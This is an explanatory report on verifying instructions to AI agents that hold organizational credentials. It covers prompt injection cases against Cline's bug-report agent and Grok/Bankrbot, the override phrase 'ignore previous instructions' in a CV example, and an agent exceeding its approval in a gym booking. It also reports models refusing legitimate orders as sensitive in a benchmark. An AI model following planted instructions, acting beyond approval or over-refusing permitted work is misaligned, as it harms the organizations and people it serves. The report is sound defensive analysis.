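# How AI Agents That Publish, Sign and Pay for Organizations Can Verify Their Instructions

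## What an AI agent can do with an organization's credentials

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines agents by the same two parts in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026): one or more generative models, and "scaffolding software" through which a model gets its tools. Organizations now connect agents to their official accounts, signing keys and bank accounts so that the agents can post, sign and pay without staff doing each job by hand. Anyone who can steer such an agent can do the same things in the organization's name, and attackers have already taken over official channels in this way.

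A tool is a function that the model can call, such as searching a mailbox, reading a file or submitting a payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a call works. The software shows the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model writes a structured request that names one tool and fills in the details (for a payment, the payee, amount and invoice number). The software executes the request and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then makes another request or stops. Because the model only produces text, and separate software that holds the account credentials turns that text into a payment, a check can be placed between the request and the payment.

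Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools by whether they read data, analyse it, or change something outside the agent, for instance by sending an email, editing a file or moving money. Tools that change something rose from 27 percent of estimated use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Stein based these estimates on download counts, and a downloaded tool may never run, so the figures are better evidence of what developers install than of what agents do. Most of the tools that change something are for medium-stakes work such as file editing, but Stein identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing area with higher stakes.

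The powers that matter most to an organization are publishing, signing and transacting. Publishing means putting out a statement under the organization's name, on its verified account, website or mailing list. Signing means attaching the organization's signature, often a cryptographic one, to a document or software release so that recipients treat it as genuine. Transacting means committing money or goods. All three depend on an *institutional credential*, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder publish, sign or pay in the organization's name.

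### The parties to a delegated act

When a clerk pays a bill through online banking, the bank deals with one person who works for one employer. An agent adds parties, and Surapani and colleagues count five:

- the person who asks for the task;
- the organization that deploys the agent, sets its rules and supplies its credentials;
- the agent, which interprets the request and picks the tools;
- any sub-agents, which the agent starts to handle parts of the job;
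- the service at the far end (a bank, a social network, a mailbox) that receives the request and executes it.

An agent's *principal* is the person or organization it acts for and whose instructions it should follow. A user's request may conflict with what the organization deploying the agent allows. An employee may ask for something the organization forbids, or the organization may have connected a tool that this employee isn't authorized to use. A connected service can be both a resource the agent is allowed to use and a source of text from outsiders. For example, the agent may have permission to read a mailbox full of messages from strangers.

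In an invented example, the deploying organization is a regional water utility. Its agent performs about 400 outward acts a day, publishing service notices, issuing purchase orders and paying invoices. The agent deals with 40 approved suppliers and may pay up to 5,000 euros at a time and 20,000 euros a day. Requests come from people such as an engineer who needs a notice about a burst main and a clerk with a stack of invoices. One sub-agent reads incoming invoices. The services the agent uses are the utility's bank, its suppliers' ordering systems, its website and its social media accounts.

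Over an eight-hour day, 400 acts average one every 72 seconds. Four payments at the ceiling use up the day's allowance, so if something outside the model enforces the limits, an agent completely controlled by an attacker can pay out at most 20,000 euros before the next day begins. Spending limits would not stop the agent from publishing a false warning that the tap water is contaminated, because publishing a notice costs nothing.

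*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A water utility could follow this advice and still let an agent reschedule meter readings, but letting an agent tell a whole region whether its water is safe to drink would go beyond what the agencies recommend.

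### Authentication and authorization

*Authentication* establishes who or what sent a message, and *authorization* establishes whether that sender may order a particular act. People often confuse the two, partly because logging in to an ordinary website seems to settle both.

One of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios shows that a command can be authenticated even when the person who requested it had no authority to do so. An organization gives an agent broad write access to company devices so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The devices correctly authenticated the command, which came from the real update agent with a real credential. But nobody checked whether this employee was allowed to order the deletion of firewall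 logs, which investigators would want to see if they suspected the employee of wrongdoing. The system checked only the agent's own permissions, which covered the deletion.

Surapani and colleagues put the general point as a question about the act. It isn't enough that the agent holds a credential; the specific action has to fall within what the right principal delegated, for this task. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, also list authentication, authorization and prompt injection as separate problems. They mostly pose questions about them, and NIST has yet to turn the answers into guidelines. On the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NIST centre in charge has released a summary of the comments it received and is asking for more. ("SI" is for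 super intelligence, the term the centre now uses where it used to write AI.)

### The confused deputy

The update agent is a new example of a *confused deputy*, a program that has more authority than whoever is making the request and ends up using that authority for the requester's purposes. Norm Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

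Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. The company wanted statistics on which features of the language people used, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX, where the statistics file was. SYSX also held the company's billing records. Users could ask the compiler for debugging output and name a file to receive it. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it proceed, and debugging text replaced the billing records.

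Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write users' output in SYSX, but some requests to write there might be legitimate. It could refuse that one file name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one was added. The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong, although nobody had changed it, when the company gave the compiler its extra permission.

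He argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which to use for a given file. He proposes using a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file. The user would have to supply one for the debugging output, and a user without permission to write to the billing records would have no capability for that file.

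An agent at the water utility is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds the utility's credentials and takes requests from engineers and clerks, who have quite different rights. Unless someone builds the agent to distinguish between those rights, it carries out every request with the utility's full authority.

### Prompt injection

Hardy's user was at least allowed to use the program, but a request to a language model can come from someone who has no access to the agent at all. *Prompt injection* is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instruction, and it is *indirect* when it sits in material that the agent reads for its task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells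 the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may follow that line instead of assessing it as part of the CV.

Web developers had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. They can prevent this by passing the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. David C thinks that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text before it, and the instructions and the data are both part of that text.

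Developers do mark that stream with tags that separate their own rules, the user's messages and tool output, intending tool output to inform the model without commanding it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined whether the model's internal activations preserve these distinctions. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers to recognize the tag from the activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When applied to injected text, the classifiers identified the role the text imitated instead of the role on its label. For example, the model internally represents a command on a web page as user text if it sounds like a user wrote it, even though it is tagged as tool output.

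The more strongly a planted command registered as the wrong role, the more often the attack succeeded, although success rates differ widely between models and attacks. Ye and colleagues also point out that a model can refuse a planted command simply because it resembles attacks from training. Such a refusal offers little protection against an attack with unfamiliar wording.

So a language model can make two mistakes. It can take a stranger's text for its principal's, and even when the requester is genuine, it can use the wrong authority to serve the request, as the compiler did. Surapani and colleagues describe how both can happen in one task. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes this instruction to a finance sub-agent but drops the restriction that the task was read-only. The sub-agent calls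 the payment service with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The service has authenticated its caller correctly but has no way to detect that the order came from an email.

David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends planning for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. This is reasonable even for a model that resists nearly every attack in testing, because an attacker can try many times, and one success may be enough if the act is a payment or a public warning. In the worst case, the utility could lose 20,000 euros a day and the attacker could announce anything about the water.

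### Copied credentials, deceived agents and plain errors

An attacker may copy the credential and use it without the agent. Many services accept a static key or a "bearer token" from anyone who presents it, and according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article on agents and identity, organizations often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. In the utility's case, the bank would receive payment requests from the attacker's laptop under the agent's name. If the 5,000-euro limit existed only in the agent's software, it would not apply to those requests. The utility can stop them by cancelling the key and issuing a new one.

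An attacker can also deceive the agent without copying its key. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to an organization's finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully crafted requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. Replacing the key would not help here, because the agent would read the same poisoned material and make the same payment with the new key. Copying a key and deceiving an agent are both cases of *stolen authority*, in which someone the organization did not authorize exercises its power to speak or act.

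An agent can also do harm without an attacker. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user was genuine and the task was ordinary, so neither a stricter login for the user nor a filter for planted text would have prevented this. In its request for information, NIST also treats harm from uncompromised models as a separate risk from adversarial attacks. Even without an attack, an agent at the utility that got one act in a thousand wrong would produce a wrong payment, order or notice every two and a half days.

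These cases can look identical to the bank, because in each one it receives a valid credential and a payment within the limits. The organization's own records may not help much either. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 percent of organizations could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. In the rest, someone investigating a wrong payment may be unable to tell whether to replace the key, look for a poisoned invoice or rewrite the agent's instructions.

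## Four takeovers of official channels and the check each one lacked

Four takeovers between January 2024 and May 2026 are publicly documented well enough to show how an outsider came to speak or pay in someone else's name. The takeover of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's X account involved no AI agent, so it serves as a baseline. The other three went through Meta's AI support assistant, an agent that sorted bug reports for the software company Cline, and the agents Grok and Bankrbot on X.

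Each case involved several mistakes, and more than one fix would have helped. A strict test for a missing check is whether it would have blocked the false post, release or payment even if every other mistake had still been made.

### The SEC's X account, January 2024

In early January 2024, investors were waiting for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to decide whether exchanges could list funds that hold bitcoin. Only the commission could make that decision, by a vote. Its staff used an X account, @SECGov, to publicize decisions that the agency had already published on its website. The SEC (2024) described the takeover of the account in a series of statements. The most detailed came from its chair, Gary Gensler, on January 12 and from a spokesperson on January 22.

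Shortly after 4 pm Eastern time on January 9, an intruder gained control of the mobile number linked to the account. The intruder apparently used a "SIM swap", which means getting a phone company to move a customer's number to another device, which then receives the customer's calls and texts. The intruder then used the number to reset the account's password. The SEC found no sign that the intruder had entered its systems. Two weeks later, law enforcement was still investigating how the intruder got the phone company to make the switch and how they knew which number was linked to the account.

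At 4:11 pm the intruder posted that the commission had approved the bitcoin funds. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the price of bitcoin jumped briefly. The next day the commission did approve the funds, in a split vote. The false announcement was so plausible that anyone who judged it by whether it sounded like the SEC, or by whether the decision was likely, would have let it through.

Staff used Gensler's official X account to warn the public at 4:26 pm, 15 minutes after the false post. They deleted the post and put a correction on @SECGov at 4:42 pm. The SEC believes the intruder lost access between 4:40 and 5:30 pm, so the intruder may still have been able to post when the correction went up. The agency could warn people 16 minutes sooner than on @SECGov because it had another official account that the intruder did not control.

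The account had once used multi-factor authentication, which asks for something besides the password, such as a code from an app or a physical security key. In July 2023, SEC staff were having trouble getting into the account and asked X's support team to turn multi-factor authentication off. They regained access but left it off until after the takeover six months later. The main repair was turning it back on, and by January 22 the SEC had it on for every social media account that offered it.

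That repair might not have stopped this intruder. Some services send the extra code by text message, so whoever controls the phone number receives it. The SEC did not specify in its statements which kind of code it had used. Austin Berglas of the security firm BlueVoyant told SC Media that a code from an authenticator app would probably have kept the intruder out even after a successful SIM swap. The missing check was therefore a second proof of identity that did not depend on the phone number.

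Gensler also said in his statement that the SEC announces its actions on its website and uses social media only to amplify them. X did not enforce that rule and published whatever a logged-in user posted, without checking it against the SEC's website. An organization that gives an agent a social media login has the same problem. It can program the agent to post only what is already on the website, but an intruder who logs in to the account directly bypasses that rule.

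### Meta's support assistant, April and May 2026

Password recovery was the weak point at Meta too, but there an AI assistant handled it. In March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and that the assistant would be able to reset passwords. An account's owner has the authority to post on it, but Meta needs some power over every account to let locked-out owners back in, and it gave the assistant part of that power.

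Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives the company's account of the failure. People locked out of Instagram could ask the assistant to email them a password reset link. The system should have sent the link only if the address they gave matched the one on file for the account. Because of a bug, it skipped this check and sent the link to whatever address the requester gave. An intruder could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

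Over the last weekend of May, intruders briefly covered the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images and messages, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. 404 Media named the cosmetics retailer Sephora as another victim. On Telegram, hackers boasted of also taking short account names that they valued at more than half a million dollars in total.

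It is less certain that hackers used the assistant in the best known of these takeovers, that of the Obama White House account. Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that it involved this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The evidence that it did is mostly that the defacements came as instructions for abusing the assistant were spreading on Telegram, and that the hackers who posted a video of the method also boasted by linking to pictures of the defaced accounts.

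The abuse had started well before that weekend. Meta told Maine's attorney general that it began around April 17, as this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reported, and Meta discovered it on May 31, 44 days later. Meta notified 20,225 people. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) notes that Meta calls this number an upper bound, although this week in security describes it as a minimum. Meta's reason is that some people who reset a password this way may have been the real owners, and it gave the same reason for the 37 users in Nebraska.

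Meta switched the assistant off on the day it discovered the abuse and cancelled every outstanding reset link the faulty code had produced. It also made affected users authenticate again and choose new passwords. It promised to fix the email comparison before bringing the assistant back, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

#### Prompt injection or a missing ownership check

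Most news coverage said the attackers carried out the takeovers by tricking a chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as open to persuasion as human support workers, whom callers have long talked into giving them access to other people's accounts. On this view, the incident was a kind of prompt injection, and the fix would be a model that is harder to persuade.

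Meta told Nebraska that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the fault lay in separate code. The other evidence mostly supports this account, though Meta had just promoted AI support to all its users and so had an interest in clearing the AI. The intruders used the chat window meant for users' requests to ask for the service the assistant existed to provide. They didn't need to disguise their request or get the model to drop its rules. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* similarly reports that the chatbot treated whoever it was talking to as the account's owner.

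A stricter model might have refused some of these intruders, but only by guessing from how they wrote. An honest owner who has lost access to an old mailbox and a thief who never had it can type the same sentence. Meta had the address on file, which could tell the two apart. The missing check was a comparison of that address with the one in the request. A few lines of ordinary code could have done this, and the check would have held even if an intruder had completely persuaded the model. The assistant was therefore a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler, more than a victim of prompt injection, because it used its authority over every account for a requester who had authority over none.

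Descriptions of what the assistant did differ slightly. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers' video shows the assistant linking a new email address to the account and sending a one-time code there, while Meta wrote that a reset link went to an address that did not belong to the account. In both descriptions, the address was not compared with the one already on the account.

#### What the institutions could have done

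The hackers said their method failed against every account with two-factor authentication, and Meta's letter also limits the break-ins to accounts without it. Krebs on Security adds that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have stopped them. A texted code would have been much less useful at the SEC, where the intruder controlled the phone number, than at Meta, where the intruder controlled only an email address.

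The deceived agent belonged to Meta. The institutions named on the accounts had not deployed it, configured it or given it a credential, and they couldn't correct its code. Users who lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. The institutions could, however, turn on two-factor authentication and keep a list of the accounts that carry their name, including those they no longer use. The Obama White House account had been inactive since 2017, according to The Next Web, but a post on it would still have looked official.

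The invented water utility faces the same risk. Even if its managers restricted their own agent perfectly, a false warning about the tap water could still appear on the utility's social media page, because the platform company also has an agent with power over that page. The managers should therefore ask how each platform restores lost accounts, as well as how their own agent logs in.

### Cline's software release, February 2026

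Cline makes an open-source AI coding assistant and distributes the command-line version through npm, a public registry from which developers install software packages. Its maintainers have the authority to release new versions, and they did so with publishing tokens, which are strings of characters that npm and other online software stores accept as proof that a release comes from the publisher.

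On December 21, 2025, the maintainers added an AI agent to their project's page on GitHub, a site where developers keep code and the public can report bugs. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude model, read each new report and prepared a response. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by filing a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine it was working on.

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) describes how this arrangement put the publishing tokens within an attacker's reach. The agent could read the project's code and write on bug reports, but it could not publish anything. However, it shared a cache (files that automated jobs keep to save time) with the job that published a test version of the software each night. An attacker could plant text in a bug report that led the agent to run commands, and those commands could leave altered files in the cache. The nightly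 job, which had the publishing tokens, would later load those files.

Adnan Khan pointed out in *Clinejection* (2026) that those tokens, meant for publishing nightly test versions, could also publish the ordinary releases that most users install. Two of the stores Cline used tie a token to the publisher instead of to one product, and on npm the test versions and the ordinary releases belong to the same package.

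Someone reviewing only the agent's permissions would have found little to worry about, because the danger came from the storage it shared with a more powerful program. The invented utility would have the same problem if its invoice-reading sub-agent kept its working files in the same folder as the program that sends orders to the bank. Even if the sub-agent had no permission to pay anyone, a person who could steer it could alter the files the payment program uses.

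#### What Khan demonstrated

Khan, a security researcher, found the weakness in late December and reported it to Cline on January 1, 2026. He tried to reach the company again on January 8, January 18 and February 7, but got no substantive reply. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes.

His experiment covered only the beginning of the attack. He copied Cline's project, planted a command in a bug report there, and found that the model ran it in every attempt. In an update quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), he stressed that he had not openly tested Cline's own project. He worked out the remaining steps, from the agent to the cache and then to the tokens, by reading Cline's configuration. He had exploited the same caching weakness in earlier research on other projects. Cline later confirmed that an attacker could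 have used this route.

#### What is known about the intruder

Nobody has publicly identified the person who published the unauthorized release, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that their aims were unclear. That person, or someone using the same route, left several traces. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, an investigation that used an AI forensics tool, found a hostile bug report filed with Cline on January 28, twelve days before Khan went public. Its planted text closely matched the text in Khan's own test. The investigation concludes that the intruder found that test, which was publicly visible, and copied it.

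Khan noticed that Cline's nightly job had failed several times between January 31 and February 3, in a pattern that suggested someone had tampered with the cache. On February 10 an anonymous emailer told him they had working credentials for two of Cline's stores, including npm. He passed this on to Cline.

These traces make it likely that the intruder got in through the bug-report agent. The Raptor investigation treats the hostile report as the confirmed way in. When Khan first published, he called the agent the most obvious path but said it was unclear whether the tampering had begun there. In the post-mortem extracts that describe the release, Cline says only that an unauthorized party used a compromised token.

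#### A token that outlived its cancellation

After Khan's disclosure, Cline began replacing its publishing tokens, which required *revocation* (making a credential invalid before it expires) of the old ones. Revocation worked for two of the three stores. For npm, somebody deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline checked the result on a page of npm's website that listed the organization's tokens, but the page showed none active because it did not include the exposed token.

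On February 11, after Khan had forwarded the anonymous warning, Cline assured him that all the old tokens were invalid. It had also compared every release since December 21 with its source code and found nothing unauthorized. That audit was apparently accurate, because the intruder had not yet published anything, but it could not show whether the exposed token still worked. Cline could have found that out by trying to use the token instead of looking for it in a list.

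The intruder used the token at 3:26 am Pacific time on February 17, eight days after the failed replacement, to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to Cline's security advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (OSV, 2026), the only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that the user had not asked for. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 am. Seven minutes later it marked 2.3.0 as a version to avoid, and it revoked the right token.

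The unauthorized version was available for about eight hours. Developers downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, an article for the security company StepSecurity. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports that the package had 418,545 downloads in the 30 days up to the attack, which averages about 4,650 every eight hours. Ordinary users and automated systems were fetching the latest official version, as they did every day, so the intruder did not have to lure anyone to the false release.

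Security researchers disagreed about how much harm this did. Likhith called OpenClaw dangerous to plant on a developer's machine because it can have access to files and passwords and can keep running in the background. Plate thought the affair was more like a prank, since the release installed OpenClaw but did not start its background service. Plate's reading fits the evidence better, and Cline's advisory also rates the severity as low. But the intruder chose to install something harmless, and could have used the same token to send malicious code to the same machines.

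#### The check that would have blocked the release

Cline's publishing process already required a maintainer to approve ordinary releases. The intruder sent the release straight to npm, which accepted the token without that approval.

npm offers publishers another method, called trusted publishing. The project's release process on GitHub proves its identity to npm and receives a credential that soon expires, and npm attaches a record of where the release came from. Plate found from the package's records that Cline had turned this method on but had apparently never turned off publishing with the older, long-lived tokens. Version 2.3.0 had no record of origin, and an ordinary user account had published it. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged it for these reasons 14 minutes after it appeared, according to Likhith, whose company sells such monitoring.

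The missing check was a rule making npm refuse any release that did not come through Cline's own release process. Cline had deleted the wrong token, but under this rule the surviving token could not have been used to publish. The rule would not have been a complete defence in January, when an intruder who had altered the nightly job might have published from inside the approved process. By February 17 Cline had removed the bug-report agent and stopped its publishing jobs from using the shared cache, so the old token was the remaining way to publish an unauthorized release.

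Cline's advisory lists publishing through GitHub among the repairs, although Plate and Likhith both found it already in use. It probably became the only method after the attack. Cline also promised to respond sooner to security reports and admitted to Khan that it should not have taken a public disclosure in February for the company to address a report from January 1.

### Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026

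Someone emptied a cryptocurrency wallet belonging to the chatbot Grok without copying any credential, unlike Cline's intruder, who needed a copied token to publish. Grok, made by xAI, answers people on X through its own account. Bankrbot, an agent run by the company Bankr, carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to posts on X.

It is unclear who had authority over the wallet. Bankr's system had created it automatically for Grok's X account. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI administered the wallet and Grok's X account alone controlled it. In practice, a post from Grok could spend the money. Grok writes posts in reply to strangers, so a stranger had some influence over what those posts contained.

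In early May, the attacker used that influence by writing to Grok in Morse code. Grok's public reply decoded the message into a plain instruction for Bankrbot to send tokens to the attacker. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and carried it out. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, which pieced together this sequence from posts on X, emphasizes that the attacker never touched the wallet's private keys, the secret numbers that authorize its transactions.

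The attacker had also sent the wallet a digital membership token for Bankr's service beforehand. According to BeInCrypto, the token unlocked the wallet's full ability to transfer funds. An outsider could therefore increase what the agent could spend without asking anyone responsible for the money.

Bankrbot reported on May 4 that it had sent 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) estimates their value at $150,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto put it near $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The theft took a single transaction, so no one had hours to notice and stop it, as people did at Cline. The attacker quickly transferred the tokens and sold them.

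Bankr said that about 80 percent of the funds came back, which leaves between $30,000 and $40,000 missing at the reported values. According to TodayOnChain, a group of DRB holders called the DRB Task Force disputed Bankr's account of the return and said the attacker offered to give money back only after being identified by community members. If so, most of the money came back because the attacker was identified, and Bankr's safeguards had little to do with it.

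To secure the connection between the agents, Bankr stopped its system from acting on replies on X and let users limit which internet addresses could send commands and what each access key could do.

#### Why a valid post was not a valid order

Bankr and the OECD both call the theft a prompt injection, and the term fits better here than it does for Meta because the attacker's message to Grok concealed a payment order. But making Grok more resistant to such text would have been a weak remedy. Asking a chatbot to decode Morse code is harmless, and Grok's reply did damage only because another program acted on it. CryptoSlate locates the weakness in this "handoff from language to authority".

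Bankrbot authenticated the reply correctly. It came from Grok's account, and no intruder had logged in. But nobody entitled to spend the money had authorized the payment. Checking the account again would not have revealed this, and a stronger password or a second login factor on Grok's account would not have prevented the payment, which makes this case quite different from the SEC's.

The missing check was approval from a person authorized to spend from the wallet, given through a channel that strangers could not write to, either directly or through Grok. There was no administrator to ask, so this check would have made Bankrbot refuse the payment, which would have been correct. A rule limiting payments to known recipients would also have stopped it.

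An organization can set up the same arrangement without noticing. Suppose the invented utility's agent answers customers' questions in public, and a contractor's ordering system accepts the agent's posts as instructions. A customer could then place an order in the utility's name by asking the agent to translate or repeat a sentence containing the order. To find such connections, the utility would have to list the other programs that act on what its agent writes, as well as the tools the agent can use.

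All four missing checks are comparisons or refusals that ordinary software can carry out, and none depends on a language model recognizing an attack.

| Takeover | What the intruder obtained | What followed | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, January 2024 | The phone number linked to the X account, and through it a new password | A false announcement about bitcoin funds, with a public warning after 15 minutes | A second proof of identity at login that does not depend on the phone number |
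| Meta, April and May 2026 | Password reset links for other people's Instagram accounts | Up to 20,225 hijacked accounts over about six weeks | Comparing the requester's email address with the one on file |
| Cline, February 2026 | A publishing token that still worked after Cline believed it had revoked it | An unauthorized release, on offer for about eight hours and downloaded about 4,000 times | Refusal by npm of any release from outside Cline's own release process |
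| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | A public reply from Grok worded as a payment order | A transfer of 3 billion tokens, about 80 percent of it returned according to Bankr | Approval by a person entitled to spend from the wallet |

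## Establishing who is giving the instruction

Before an agent carries out an instruction, the software around it has to settle four questions, in this order:

1. Is the sender who they claim to be?
2. Does that person still hold the role?
3. May that role order this act?
4. Is the order fresh and unaltered?

A phishing-resistant login shows who the sender is. Once the software knows that, it can look up the sender's role and powers in a current record of who may order what. A signature over the exact order exposes any alteration, and an expiry time plus a single-use number show whether the order has expired or been used before. If any check fails, the software rejects the order.

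Popular agent software leaves most of this out. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi et al., 2026) traced the code of OpenClaw (the agent that Cline's intruder planted) and three related systems. All four check whether a message may reach the agent, then pass it to the model as text without a verified identifier for the sender or a list of what the sender may do. One adds the sender's unverified first name. Another keeps a stable identifier for each user but drops it before the text reaches the model. OpenClaw's developers designed it for one trusted operator, but an organization has many operators with different rights.

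Siu and colleagues also tested whether models decide well when they do get this information. They wrote 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but they differ in one fact that the surrounding software guarantees, such as whether it has verified the author of a memo asking the agent to email a client list. A model passes only if it acts in one scenario and refuses in the other. Ten models from early 2026 passed 49 percent of pairs when given these facts. Without them, the two scenarios look identical, and the models passed 5.8 percent by chance. The researchers calculated that also blocking every unauthorized act in ordinary code would raise the 49 percent to 63 percent. In the remaining pairs, the models failed to carry out orders they should have, and the most common reason they gave was that the material was sensitive.

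Who can spend an organization's money shouldn't depend on a model's score, even though newer models may score higher. The answers to the four questions should come from a *policy check*, which is ordinary code that runs outside the model and allows or refuses each act under fixed rules. A policy check can stop a wrong payment, but it can't make a model publish a genuine notice that the model has refused to publish, so the engineers at the invented water utility also need a way to announce a burst main without the agent.

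### What a name, a voice or a face proves

People recognize colleagues by their names, their manner of writing, their phone numbers and their faces. An impostor can copy all of these.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which someone changed their display name on Discord, a chat service, to match the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the agent had already dealt with this person, the agent noticed that the account's permanent user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and began preparing to shut down the system. The researchers suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions as a partial remedy. Having the chat software compare the IDs would be safer, because the model would then have no judgement to make.

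Writing style and caller ID are weak evidence of who is giving an instruction. A language model can imitate a manager's emails from a few samples, and callers can fake the number that appears on the screen.

Seeing faces on a video call failed to protect Arup, a British engineering firm, from fraud in January 2024. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator that June, gives the police account without naming the firm. An email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain invited an employee in Hong Kong to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The fraudsters had fabricated the meeting in advance from public video and audio, so nobody in it could respond to him. After giving him instructions, they ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment orders by instant message.

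The employee authorized 15 transfers, worth about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), to five bank accounts. Hong Kong Free Press reported in *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) that he was the only genuine participant in the call. Fortune (2024) reported that he had put aside some initial suspicions and discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. This was about a week after the first contact.

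Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that the fraudsters had not compromised any of the firm's systems. A stronger login at the bank would not have helped, because a real employee was authorizing the transfers. The employee had no proof that the orders came from the chief financial officer, but the faces on the screen made him trust text messages that anyone could have sent. An agent that takes payment orders is in the same position as this employee.

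Hong Kong's police advise asking a person on a video call to turn their head. This would probably have exposed the fraud in the Arup meeting, since a recording can't respond. The test is less useful against a live deepfake. Greig made one of himself in about 45 minutes with free software. He found it unconvincing, but it was an amateur's first attempt. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) puts people's accuracy at spotting deepfakes at 55 to 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

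The method is still in use. US prosecutors have charged three people with using AI to impersonate executives and attorneys and steal about $129 million, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The charges are unproven. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) describes the alleged pattern, in which a fake chief executive announces a secret deal and a fake lawyer then calls with the bank details. The lawyer's call seems to confirm the chief executive's announcement, but the same people are behind both.

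### Logging in and looking up the role

A passkey replaces the password with two mathematically linked keys. The user keeps the private key on a phone, laptop or small hardware device, and the service keeps the public key. When the user logs in, the service sends a random challenge. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, the device signs the challenge with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public key. The browser ties each passkey to the real website's address, so a lookalike site cannot obtain a signature that works on the real one. The user also has no code that a caller could talk them into reading out.

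A genuine login doesn't show that the person still has the job. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, a proposal by executives of the identity and payments company ChainIT, make a similar point about credentials. A signature and an expiry date show that a credential is genuine and within its term, but somebody may have revoked it since. The software must therefore consult the current record or use a recent signed copy. They limit the copy's age like this:

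current time − time of the copy ≤ the smaller of (limit for this level of risk, limit in the organization's policy)

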